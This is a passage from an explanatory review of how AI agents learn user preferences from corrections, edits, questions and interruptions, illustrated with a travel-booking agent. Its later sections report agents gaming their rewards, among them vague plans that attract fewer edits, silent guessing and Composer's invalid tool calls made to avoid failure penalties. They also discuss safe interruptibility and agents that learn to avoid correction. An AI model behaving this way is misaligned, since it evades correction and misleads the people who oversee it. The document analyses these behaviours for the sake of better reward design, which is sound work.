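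With no limit on the number of constraints, the best fit would ban everything the person hasn't done. Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time and stop when the next one barely improves the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another option, a penalty that grows with the number of constraints.

The method can still infer false constraints when there is little data. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a permissive stopping rule, it fitted the behaviour closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle, it located the obstacle but also inferred three constraints that didn't exist. An agent that has seen only a few bookings could easily make similar mistakes.

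The method also needs a good estimate of what the person would do without the constraint. Scobee and Sastry got this estimate by recording people walking through the same space with no obstacle. An agent has no record of how the traveller would book if she had no rules. If it underestimates how much she values a short journey, for instance, it may wrongly infer that she has banned layovers.

The method also rejects a constraint after a single violation. If the traveller takes one overnight flight in an emergency, the agent can no longer infer a ban on such flights, however many others she has refused. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

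### A ban or a strong preference

A few choices often can't show whether a person has a hard constraint or just a strong preference. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every $100 spent, and avoiding an overnight flight is worth $500 to the traveller. If she can choose between a morning flight and an overnight one at the same price, the model gives her a 0.7% chance of choosing the overnight flight:

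$$\frac{e^{-5}}{1+e^{-5}} \approx 0.007$$

Over five such trips, there is about a 97% chance that she would choose the morning flight every time. If she had a hard constraint, the chance would be 100%, so five morning flights are almost no evidence of whether she has one.

Choosing the morning flight is stronger evidence of a hard constraint when it costs more. If the overnight flight is $600 cheaper, a traveller with this preference would take it about 73% of the time. If she still chooses the morning flight, the odds that she has a hard constraint rather than this preference rise by a factor of 3.7. She may still have a stronger preference, because if avoiding the overnight flight is worth $2,000 to her, she will almost always turn down a $600 saving.

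The agent could ask whether she would take an overnight flight to save $600, or whether any saving would change her mind. It could also put the morning flight in the plan and mention the cheaper overnight one. That would respect her constraint if she has one, and she could still choose the overnight flight if avoiding it is only a preference.

### How widely a correction applies

An agent can understand a correction and still apply it in the wrong places. *RLVF* (2024) measured this with 100 pieces of verbal feedback, each intended for only some contexts. After a model had learned from the feedback, the researchers tested it on prompts where the feedback applied and prompts where it didn't. Their training method, C3PO, substantially reduced the use of feedback where it was irrelevant and only slightly reduced its use where it was relevant.

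An agent that stores rules as text can record their limits explicitly. *TellOnce*, by Zhou and colleagues, uses a language model to extract the behaviour the user wants from each correction, along with its scope, conditions and exceptions. The system doesn't store instructions for a single task, and it leaves a rule inactive if its scope is unclear. If a user deletes an overnight flight without explaining why, the system should therefore not create an active rule. This avoids overgeneralising, but the user may have to repeat the correction. *MindMemOS* also uses one-off corrections to fix or remove memories that wrongly record something temporary as a lasting preference.

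TellOnce reduced repeated mistakes on new travel-planning tasks for three simulated users. With GPT-5.6 Luna, agents using TellOnce violated 13.6% of preferences, compared with 36.5% for PGMem, the best alternative memory, and 56.5% with no memory. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 12.6%, 15.6% and 56.2%, and TellOnce's advantage over PGMem was within the variation between users.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from getting the scope right. In Zhou and colleagues' separate test on coding tasks, agents followed 55.0% of applicable preferences when shown all the rules and 54.0% when shown only the relevant ones. This rose to 70.1% when the rules had explicit conditions and a checker compared the agent's work with the rules. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the checking. The coding test also covered only preferences that applied, so it wouldn't have penalised an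 agent for following a rule where it didn't apply.

An agent can also watch for signs that an inferred rule is wrong. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model acts on its inferred rules while a separate critic module tracks the model's failure rate. If that rate rises far enough above its past level, the critic decides whether to examine the failures, ask the user for information and change the rules. This spares the user questions while the rules are working. But a rule that is too broad may never produce a visible failure. If the agent stops showing the traveller overnight flights, she won't know she missed one she would have taken.

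### What the timing of a correction adds

All these methods use what the person changed, but the timing of the correction can also be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested this on 3,585 corrections from 120 people. Each participant spent an hour watching a robot arm place blocks into holes of matching shape and colour, and could grab the arm at any time. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour. Participants believed it was learning from them, but it was following planned paths.

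Wang and colleagues trained one model to predict when a person would intervene if the correct goal were a particular hole. Suppose the arm has turned away from the red hole but is still heading for the blue one. An intervention at that moment is more likely if the block belongs in the red hole. A second model inferred the goal from where the person grabbed the arm and the direction in which they first moved it. The researchers combined the two:

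$$P(g \mid t_c, s_c, \xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g, \xi)^{0.8}\; P(s_c \mid g)^{0.2}$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal, $t_c$ is the time of the correction, $s_c$ is its starting position and direction, and $\xi$ is the robot's planned path. The exponents set how much each kind of evidence counts.

They trained and tested the models on corrections made in the first 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the path. For the first three ranges, the combined model estimated the goal more accurately than timing or position alone. For the full path, it did worse than position alone. Near the end, people often grabbed the arm close to the correct hole, so position was already enough to identify the goal. For the same reason, timing added nothing once the person had let go of the arm. Timing is therefore most useful for estimating the goal before the correction is finished.

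The study also casts some doubt on the idea that people intervene simply because a robot's behaviour scores badly on their reward function. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion, including how smoothly it moved and how clearly its path indicated its goal, predicted corrections better than one that used only path efficiency. People may therefore sometimes correct a robot because its motion looks odd, even if it was going to succeed.

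These results may not carry over to plan edits. If the traveller deletes a flight two minutes after seeing it, she may have spent that time comparing fares or answering the phone. The order of events may be more useful than the exact delay. If she deletes the flight just after opening the hotel details, the agent has some reason to suspect that the flight conflicts with the hotel. Wang and colleagues analysed recorded sessions and did not test whether using timing improves a robot's behaviour on later tasks.

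### When the user changes the request

A user may also change a plan because her own needs or instructions have changed. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, define three ways in which a user might do this. The travel examples below show what each one implies about the agent's earlier work:

| Change | Example | What it implies about the earlier plan |
|---|---|---|
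| Addition | "I also have to arrive by Monday evening." | The plan fitted the request, but the agent could perhaps have asked about a deadline |
| Revision | "Sorry, I meant Leeds, not London." | The plan was right for the request as she had written it |
| Retraction | "It doesn't have to be under $1,500 any more." | The agent was right to obey the limit while it applied |

An agent would be wrong to conclude from the revision that she dislikes London. A developer would make a similar mistake by using the old and new plans as a preference pair without her new message.

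Agents first have to handle the change itself. To build InterruptBench, a benchmark, Zou and colleagues had a language model split each of 165 web tasks into an initial request and a later message, and they checked the messages by hand. They ran each initial request, then replayed the run and inserted the message 60% of the way through. They tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier.

The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 91 of the 165 tasks when it received an addition, compared with 22 when it never received the missing detail. Only one task succeeded without the addition and failed with it. Most of the improvement came within about ten actions of the message. Agents that never received the new message almost always failed when it was a revision but often succeeded when it was a retraction, presumably because a result that meets the withdrawn condition can still be correct.

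Some agents acknowledged a change without carrying it through. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. A travel agent could make the same mistake by noting that a conference has moved and then booking from its old search results. A traveller who corrects that booking is correcting a real mistake, even though the agent's original plan was fine.

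InterruptBench labels each change in advance, but a real agent has to work out whether a user has changed her mind. Her earlier responses can help. If the traveller approved an overnight flight yesterday and deletes it today, a standing rule against overnight flights is unlikely, because she would probably have objected the first time. It is more likely that her plans changed, unless she approved the flight without reading the details.

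## How human and machine users differ as sources of answers and edits

Most of the training methods and tests described so far used simulated users. Simulated users cost little to run, so Misra and colleagues could collect 30,000 edited texts from each kind of editor. Each simulated user has a written goal, so a program or another model can check whether the agent met it. A developer can also return a simulated user to the same point in a conversation repeatedly, as CLEAT does to compare asking a question with continuing without one. A developer can't make this comparison with a real traveller, because once she has told the agent about her deadline, nobody can find out what she would have done if it hadn't asked.

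Simulation also spares people from dealing with a half-trained model, as Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, point out. They treat the user as part of the environment in which an assistant learns:

$$o_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid o_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply, and $P$ describes how the user reacts. Training fits the policy to the $P$ that the developer supplies, so if real people react differently, the assistant has been trained for the wrong environment.

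### Where the gain on GAIA came from

The gain that Mozannar and colleagues measured on 162 GAIA tasks shows how much a simulated user's knowledge matters. They tested two simulated users, neither with tools. One ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the GPT-4o behind Magentic-UI's agents, and had no extra information. The other ran on GPT-4o but had side information, including a human-written plan for solving each task.

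Either user could comment on the agents' plan and answer requests for help. If the agents produced no final answer, the user supplied one.

| Simulated user | Tasks completed | Tasks where the agents asked for help | Requests per task, where they asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None | None |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Same model with side information | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

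Requests for help can explain only part of these gains. The agents completed 20 more tasks with the stronger model but asked it for help in only about seven tasks. With the informed user, they completed 35 more and asked for help in about 16. The rest of the improvement must have come from comments on plans, final answers from the user, or chance.

The informed user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because the written plans often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues tuned the prompt so that the user would guide the agents without revealing the answer, but the user still revealed it in 6% of tasks where Magentic-UI produced the final answer, which is probably about eight more. At worst, these 37 tasks account for the whole gain of 35. They probably account for less, since some of the user's answers may have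 been wrong and the agents might have solved some of the tasks alone.

Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. The results are a lower bound only if real users are as knowledgeable and attentive as the simulated one, and few people have a worked solution to the task they are delegating. The result with o4-mini mainly shows that adding a better model to the team helps. Neither result is much evidence about preferences, because each GAIA question has the same correct answer for every user.

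### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Researchers relied on simulated users for years but rarely checked them against people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons of how the two behave as scarce. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported a large comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of an airline or an online shop. They had 451 people play the customer, then had 31 simulated users do the same tasks with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

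The simulated customers were wordier and more polite. These are the shares of messages with each feature for people and for GPT-4o:

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The figures are approximate because they come from word lists and pattern matching, but they fit the examples Zhou and colleagues give. When something goes wrong, a person may write "This is ridiculous", while a simulated customer politely offers another email address for the agent to try. A simulated customer may also open with a full name, email address, order number and date, where a person would say only that she needs help with a return.

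A simulated customer who volunteers everything leaves the agent with nothing to ask about, so an agent trained on such customers would learn that clarifying questions rarely help. For example, if a simulated traveller always states her deadline, the agent gets no practice at noticing when a real traveller hasn't stated hers.

Most of the general-purpose simulators also overstated the agent's success rate, which was 63.6% with people and as high as 77.8% with simulated customers. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulations overestimated the agent on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model behind the simulated user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated users represented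 speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least accurately, so a developer can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

Models are also poor substitutes for customers when rating an agent. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the agent, it overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, although it was slightly too strict about whether the task had succeeded. The benchmark's own score also often disagreed with people's judgments. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes.

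Some of that disagreement may come from customers' mistakes. The score is based on the final state of a database, which the customer can't see. A traveller may be satisfied when the conversation ends and discover later that the agent booked the wrong date. Her rating and the score measure different things, so a developer who trains on only one of them will miss some failures.

These problems are hard to fix with a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried adding a description of the differences they had found to GPT-5-mini's prompt on 50 tasks. Some features became more like people's, but the simulator's overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

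The gap between real and simulated users is probably wider than this study found, because the human participants were also playing a role. Each had a written description of the customer's goal, so none had to work out what they wanted. The comparison could not detect how a simulated user would differ from a traveller who recognises a good hotel only when she sees it.

### Training against an easy partner

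An assistant might still learn something useful from unrealistic simulated users. Suh and colleagues tested this by using GRPO to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, changing only the simulated user between copies. Other language models, which were given the user's hidden intent, scored each conversation.

The simplest simulator was an ordinary model told to act like a user. The second version opened with a message from a real person, and the third also varied the users' personalities, making some impatient, for instance. The last was a model fine-tuned on the users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

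Suh and colleagues then had 283 people work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one, for at least five turns. The table also includes WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations on which language models judged the replies. The win rates compare each trained assistant with the starting model:

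| Simulated user in training | Score with the simplest simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.5 | 60.9 | | |
| Simplest role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Real opening message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Varied personalities | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

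Training with the simplest simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points in conversations with that simulator, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the starting model. An evaluation that used the same simulator for training and testing would have shown only the large gain. Testing with a different simulator, where the score dropped to 72.9, gives some warning of the problem and costs far less than a study with people.

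Patel and colleagues tested their agent in ADAPT on unseen users who had new preferences but were the same kind of simulated user. CLEAT's gains on new tasks also came from simulated users. Such tests can show that an agent has learned more than one person's preferences, but not that it can draw out a real person's preferences.

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage on WildBench may be slightly inflated, because the benchmark and the simulator's training data come from separate parts of the same collection of conversations. The benefit was smaller in the study with people, which avoids that problem.

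Larger user simulators produced better assistants only when the simulators had been fine-tuned on human data. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the starting model in 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of WildBench cases, respectively. Among simulators that only role-played users, newer and larger models gave no significant improvement. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently without writing more like a user.

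Zhou and colleagues found that simulators fine-tuned on human conversations worked badly for agent tasks. UserLM-8B, which inspired Suh and colleagues' simulator, scored only 62.0 for similarity to people and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The two studies used simulators for different tasks. A simulated user in a writing chat mainly has to react as a person would, but one booking a flight also has to keep to a budget and a deadline for many turns and reveal each at a plausible moment. That may be too much for a small model that has learned mostly to imitate how people write. Suh and colleagues' assistants used no tools, and their benefit disappeared on coding and maths, so it is still unclear which kind of simulator would best train an agent.

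### When another agent plays the user

In a team of agents, the "user" who answers a question may be the agent that delegated the work. Suppose a coordinating agent asks a flight agent to find a traveller a ticket to Berlin. The flight agent asks whether she would accept an overnight flight. The coordinator has only her original request, which doesn't mention overnight flights, but it replies that she would. The flight agent's log now contains a clear answer from its user, although the traveller never gave one.

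This example is an inference from how such teams pass messages, but agents do make a similar mistake with memory. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, agents stored many of their own unacknowledged proposals as confirmed information.

Information theory sets a limit on what the coordinator's answer can add. If $\theta$ is what the traveller wants, $H$ is everything the coordinator has learned from her, and $A$ is an answer that depends on her wishes only through $H$, then

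$$I(\theta; A) \le I(\theta; H)$$

where $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another. The answer may still help the flight agent, because the coordinator may have seen messages that the flight agent hasn't. But it can't contain anything about the traveller that the coordinator didn't already have. If the hotel agent and the car-hire agent ask the same thing and get the same reply, the logs contain three answers but only one guess.

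With a simulated user, the developer could check such an answer against the written goal, but the traveller has no written goal. A system that learns from delegated work should therefore record whether each answer came from the traveller's own words, a stored preference or a coordinator's inference. It should also pass the question on to the traveller when the answer matters and no one has asked her.

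Another agent can also make edits. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, a second model checks the reasoning and action that an agent proposes at each step, before the agent acts. It labels the step critical, exploratory or noisy. A noisy step repeats earlier work, breaks a constraint or is otherwise unhelpful. The second model leaves critical and exploratory steps unchanged. It replaces the reasoning and action in a noisy step, and the agent continues as though it had produced the new ones itself. For example, if a search agent keeps pursuing a candidate that its results have already ruled out, the second model can replace both the mistaken assumption and the next search.

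These edits were also useful as training data. In tests without the editor, an agent fine-tuned on the edited runs scored 2.2 to 2.6 points higher than one fine-tuned on its own runs, across web search, command-line work and software engineering. This difference excludes whatever an agent gains from training on its own runs. Some of it may still come from a stronger model's skill, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the replacement steps used to train the editor.

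A machine editor can check every step of thousands of runs and write out its reasoning each time, which no traveller would do. But this one edits for progress on the task, so it would have no reason to change an overnight flight that meets the request, even if the traveller would dislike it. Its edits can teach an agent to search better, but edits that reflect what the traveller wants still have to come from her.

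### When Claude Code asks and when people interrupt

The best field data on real users comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Claude Code usage study behind The Decoder's article. As tasks get harder, Claude Code asks for clarification more often and people interrupt it more often, but its questions increase faster. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

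Anthropic had Claude sort samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. These are the most common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why a person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
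| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about half of the agent's stops are about which approach the user prefers or what the request means. Many of the others are about access or test results, and those answers may not be useful in later tasks.

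People also interrupt agents for mixed reasons. In about a fifth of interruptions, the person had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed the requirements, none of which implies that the agent had done anything wrong. A developer who treated every interruption as a correction would train the agent to avoid some good work.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Those who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Use of full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking for permission, also rose from roughly 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

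Anthropic explains both trends as a change in how people supervise. New users approve or refuse each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The same objection can therefore appear in the logs as a refused permission from a new user or an interruption from an experienced one, and a system that learns from only one of these signals will learn mostly from one kind of user.

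Part of the difference may have existed from the start. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was a heavy user, perhaps a professional programmer with harder tasks, and may always have preferred to let the agent run. The figures group users by experience, so they don't show how much any one person changed.

Better agents should also receive fewer corrections to learn from. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Software is unusually easy to check because a programmer can run the code. A traveller can't test a hotel before she arrives, so she may interrupt less often even when the agent has chosen badly.

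### Four patterns of intervention

Experience is only one reason people intervene at different rates. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, 20 people each completed 20 web tasks with an agent. Half the tasks were standard, and participants chose the rest themselves. Participants could pause the agent at any point, act in the browser themselves and hand control back.

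Guo and colleagues measured how often each person intervened, how much they did, when they did it and whether they returned control. They then sorted the participants into four groups:

- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Hands-on users intervened often, usually late in the task, and took turns with the agent.
- Collaborative users made short interventions early on and nearly always handed control back.
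- Takeover users seldom intervened, but when they did, they tended to finish the task themselves.

The researchers chose the number of groups themselves, and 20 people are very few to divide four ways. The differences in behaviour still matter for anyone collecting interventions. A collaborative user leaves a record of what she changed and how the agent continued, while a takeover user may finish the booking herself, with nothing to show whether the agent could have used her correction.

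People intervened to fix errors, get past obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, and state preferences. Some preferences emerged only once the agent had started work. For example, participants said they often hadn't specified a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one they didn't want. A simulated user with a complete list of preferences could have specified the brand from the start.

Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict at each step whether a person would intervene. They report accuracy gains of 61.4–63.4 percentage points, with their best model rising from 23.9% to 85.3%. Always predicting that nobody will intervene also scores 85.3%, because people intervened at only about one step in seven.

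A better measure is the F1 score for interventions, which combines the share of interventions the model catches with the share of its predicted interventions that are right. Training mostly taught the model when people leave the agent alone, so this score rose only from 0.264 to 0.302. Predicting an intervention at every step scores 0.257.

The team also built a web agent that stops for the user only when a model predicts that the user will intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. Only four of the sixteen had used both agents, so the change of participants may explain some of the difference.

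The training data excluded the hands-off group because its members had never intervened, so there were no interventions to predict. That is reasonable for a model that predicts interventions, but it means the model learned nothing about the people whose views are hardest to infer.

### What silence can mean

A traveller may accept a plan without changes because she likes it, because she hasn't read it, or because she noticed the overnight flight and decided that changing it wasn't worth the trouble, and the record is the same in each case.

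The last two both happened in the 12-person study of Magentic-UI. Some participants checked results closely, one of them reading the code and every screenshot, while another took only a cursory look. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Another saw it looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, said that this defeated the point, and trusted it anyway. Mozannar and colleagues learned of these reactions because they had asked participants to think aloud. From an ordinary log, they could have seen only that neither user objected.

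Frequent requests for approval make inattention more likely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% doesn't show how common fatigue is. Users would accept 93% of prompts if they read every one and 7% deserved refusal, but also if they read only half, approved the rest unread, and 14% deserved refusal.

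A short calculation shows how much an unchanged plan tells the agent. Let $p$ be the chance that the traveller would object to something in the plan if she considered it, $a$ the chance that she reads that part, and $r$ the chance that she notices the problem but lets it go. If she changes nothing, the probability that she has an objection is

$$P(\text{objection} \mid \text{no change}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{1-ps}, \qquad s = a(1-r)$$

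where $s$ is the chance that she would act on an objection. These illustrative figures start from a 30% chance of an objection:

| User | $a$ | $r$ | Chance of an objection after no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and always speaks up | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8% |
| Reads about half | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Seldom reads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 26% |
| Approves automatically | 0 | Any | 30% |

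For the user who reads about half, one unchanged plan in five contains something she would have objected to. A measure of edit cost would still give that plan a perfect score. Automatic approval provides no evidence, because she never had the chance to object, so sessions with that setting should not count as approval of each action the agent took.

A person who never looks at the hotel will leave bad hotels in every plan she accepts, and collecting more of her plans won't reveal which hotels she prefers. Simulated editors don't reproduce this problem because they usually read the whole plan every time. Misra and colleagues' weak editor comes closer to a real user, but its lapses are random, so every preference eventually shows up in its edits.

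Other parts of the record can help a developer estimate $s$. If the traveller changes the flight but leaves the hotel, she probably read at least part of the plan, so the unchanged hotel is slightly stronger evidence of approval than it would be in an untouched plan. If she accepts a nine-step plan within two seconds, her acceptance is very weak evidence of approval. A complaint after the trip shows that her earlier silence wasn't approval, provided the system connects the complaint to the plan she accepted.

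A developer could also have the agent point out one detail in a small random sample of accepted plans before acting on them, such as "This flight is overnight. Is that all right?" The share of users who then change the detail would give a rough estimate of how often users accept details they would object to if asked. The sample has to stay small, because users who see these questions often will start to click through these too without reading them.

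## When learning from interventions teaches the wrong lesson

An agent trained to receive fewer corrections may become better at its tasks, or it may only learn to avoid being corrected. A developer who only counts corrections can't tell which happened, because the count falls either way.

### A vague plan that attracts fewer edits

Suppose an agent can write two kinds of trip plan. A specific plan names the flight, the hotel and the price limit. It succeeds 90% of the time, but it gives users many details to change, so its average edit cost is 0.25. A vague plan, with steps such as "find a suitable flight", succeeds only 60% of the time, but few users edit it, so its average edit cost is 0.05.

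If the reward is success minus a weight $\lambda$ times the edit cost, the expected rewards for these illustrative plans are

$$R_{\text{specific}} = 0.9 - 0.25\lambda \qquad R_{\text{vague}} = 0.6 - 0.05\lambda$$

The two plans score the same when the weight $\lambda$ is 1.5. With a weight of 1, the specific plan scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.55. With a weight of 2, the vague plan scores higher, at 0.50 to 0.40, and training pushes the agent towards a plan that fails four times as often. If the developer trains on edit cost alone, the vague plan scores higher whatever its success rate.

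The natural reply is to reward outcomes as well as low edit cost, but this reward already does that and still goes wrong when the weight is too high. It is safer to replace the penalty with a bonus that the agent earns only when the task succeeds. Say each success earns 1 plus $\lambda(1-c)$, where $c$ is the edit cost, and each failure earns nothing. If the edit cost is the same for successes and failures, the expected rewards become

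$$R_{\text{specific}} = 0.9 + 0.675\lambda \qquad R_{\text{vague}} = 0.6 + 0.57\lambda$$

and the specific plan wins at every weight. Keeping the penalty but applying it only to successes would hardly help, because the vague plan would still win once the weight passed about 1.54. The bonus isn't foolproof either. A vague plan that succeeded 75% of the time would win once the weight passed 4.

*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) applies this kind of reward to questions. The agent gets credit for asking efficiently and helpfully only if its final answer is correct. The idea seems untested for plan edits.

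### Guessing in silence

An agent that is penalized for each question may guess instead. In the earlier Berlin example, asking about the deadline raised the expected value of the booking from 0.8 to 0.92, so any penalty above 0.12 makes guessing more rewarding. That is reasonable if the penalty matches the inconvenience to the traveller. If the developer sets it higher to make the agent seem less bothersome, the agent learns to risk a bad booking even when asking would serve the traveller better. A developer reading the log would see only that the agent asks fewer questions.

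A developer can also penalise questions without meaning to. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) describes discounting, which shrinks the final reward with every step of the conversation and so discourages endless questions. If each question multiplies the reward by $\gamma$, asking about the deadline is worth $0.92\gamma$, and guessing is better whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.87.

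*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) measured what penalties do to good and bad questions. The penalties were 0.1 for questions that took the user moderate effort to answer and 0.5 for those that took a lot. A further version added a bonus of 0.05 for good interactions. These are the average numbers of questions:

| Reward for questions | Questions | Good questions | Share that were good |
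|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed most of the bad questions but also about 70% of the good ones. Judged only by the share of questions that were good, this would look like a large improvement. The bonus restored less than a fifth of the lost good questions, though some of those still missing may have been unnecessary.

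A developer could instead exempt some questions from penalties, such as those about deadlines, budgets and actions the agent can't undo. The bonus only partly tests this, because it rewarded good interactions in general and didn't exempt questions about high-stakes details.

The opposite risk arises when an agent isn't penalised for asking questions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on Composer's code edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of replies containing edits fell. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour.

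In a simplified version where a good edit earns 1, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0, the agent maximizes its expected reward by asking whenever it thinks an edit has less than an even chance of being good, even if the answer won't help. CLEAT avoids this problem by scoring a question on how the task eventually turns out.

Rewards for information can also fail when a broad question such as "Could you tell me more?" draws a long reply that greatly changes what the agent does next without supplying the missing detail. *InfoPO* (2026) checks for this by comparing broad questions with questions about specific details, after matching the replies for length. Li and colleagues guard against a related problem in CIGAsk by freezing the scoring model, so the agent can't raise its score by changing that model.

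### Interruptions that bias learning

Orseau and Armstrong studied a simpler version of these problems in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), before language model agents existed. They asked when people can interrupt a learning agent without distorting what it learns.

In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse or 1 for going outside and carrying boxes in. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in. The person wanted to keep the robot dry and had no objection to its carrying boxes.

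Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy:

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a \mid h) = \theta I(h)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the history, $a$ is an action, $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ is the behaviour that the interruption imposes. $I(h)$ is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta$ limits how often the interruption takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the best one for a world with no interruptions. $\theta$ starts below 1 and rises towards 1 to allow this, because if someone stopped a robot at the door every time, it would never learn what reward it could get outside.

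Whether an agent has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ there. The maximum refers to the best available action, whatever happened next. A Q-learning robot therefore values going outside by the boxes it could have carried, even on days when someone shut it down. Another standard method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa so.

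Deleting interrupted runs from the training data instead can introduce its own bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. Cursor had a similar problem when it initially discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

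Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward is already right and that the interruption contains no information about the task. An interruption because of rain fits that description, and so does one by a traveller who takes over a booking because she likes to enter her own card details. But when a user deletes an overnight flight from a plan, the edit usually does contain information about the task, and an agent that ignored it would keep proposing overnight flights. A developer could use the edited plan as a target or as half of a preference pair, without including the intervention itself in the reward. The agent would then learn what the user wanted without learning to avoid her edits. This combination is inferred from the theory, which researchers have tested mainly in very small environments.

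### Behaving well only where someone checks

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the analysis to all cases where the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose. They find that some algorithms ignore such changes while others learn to avoid them.

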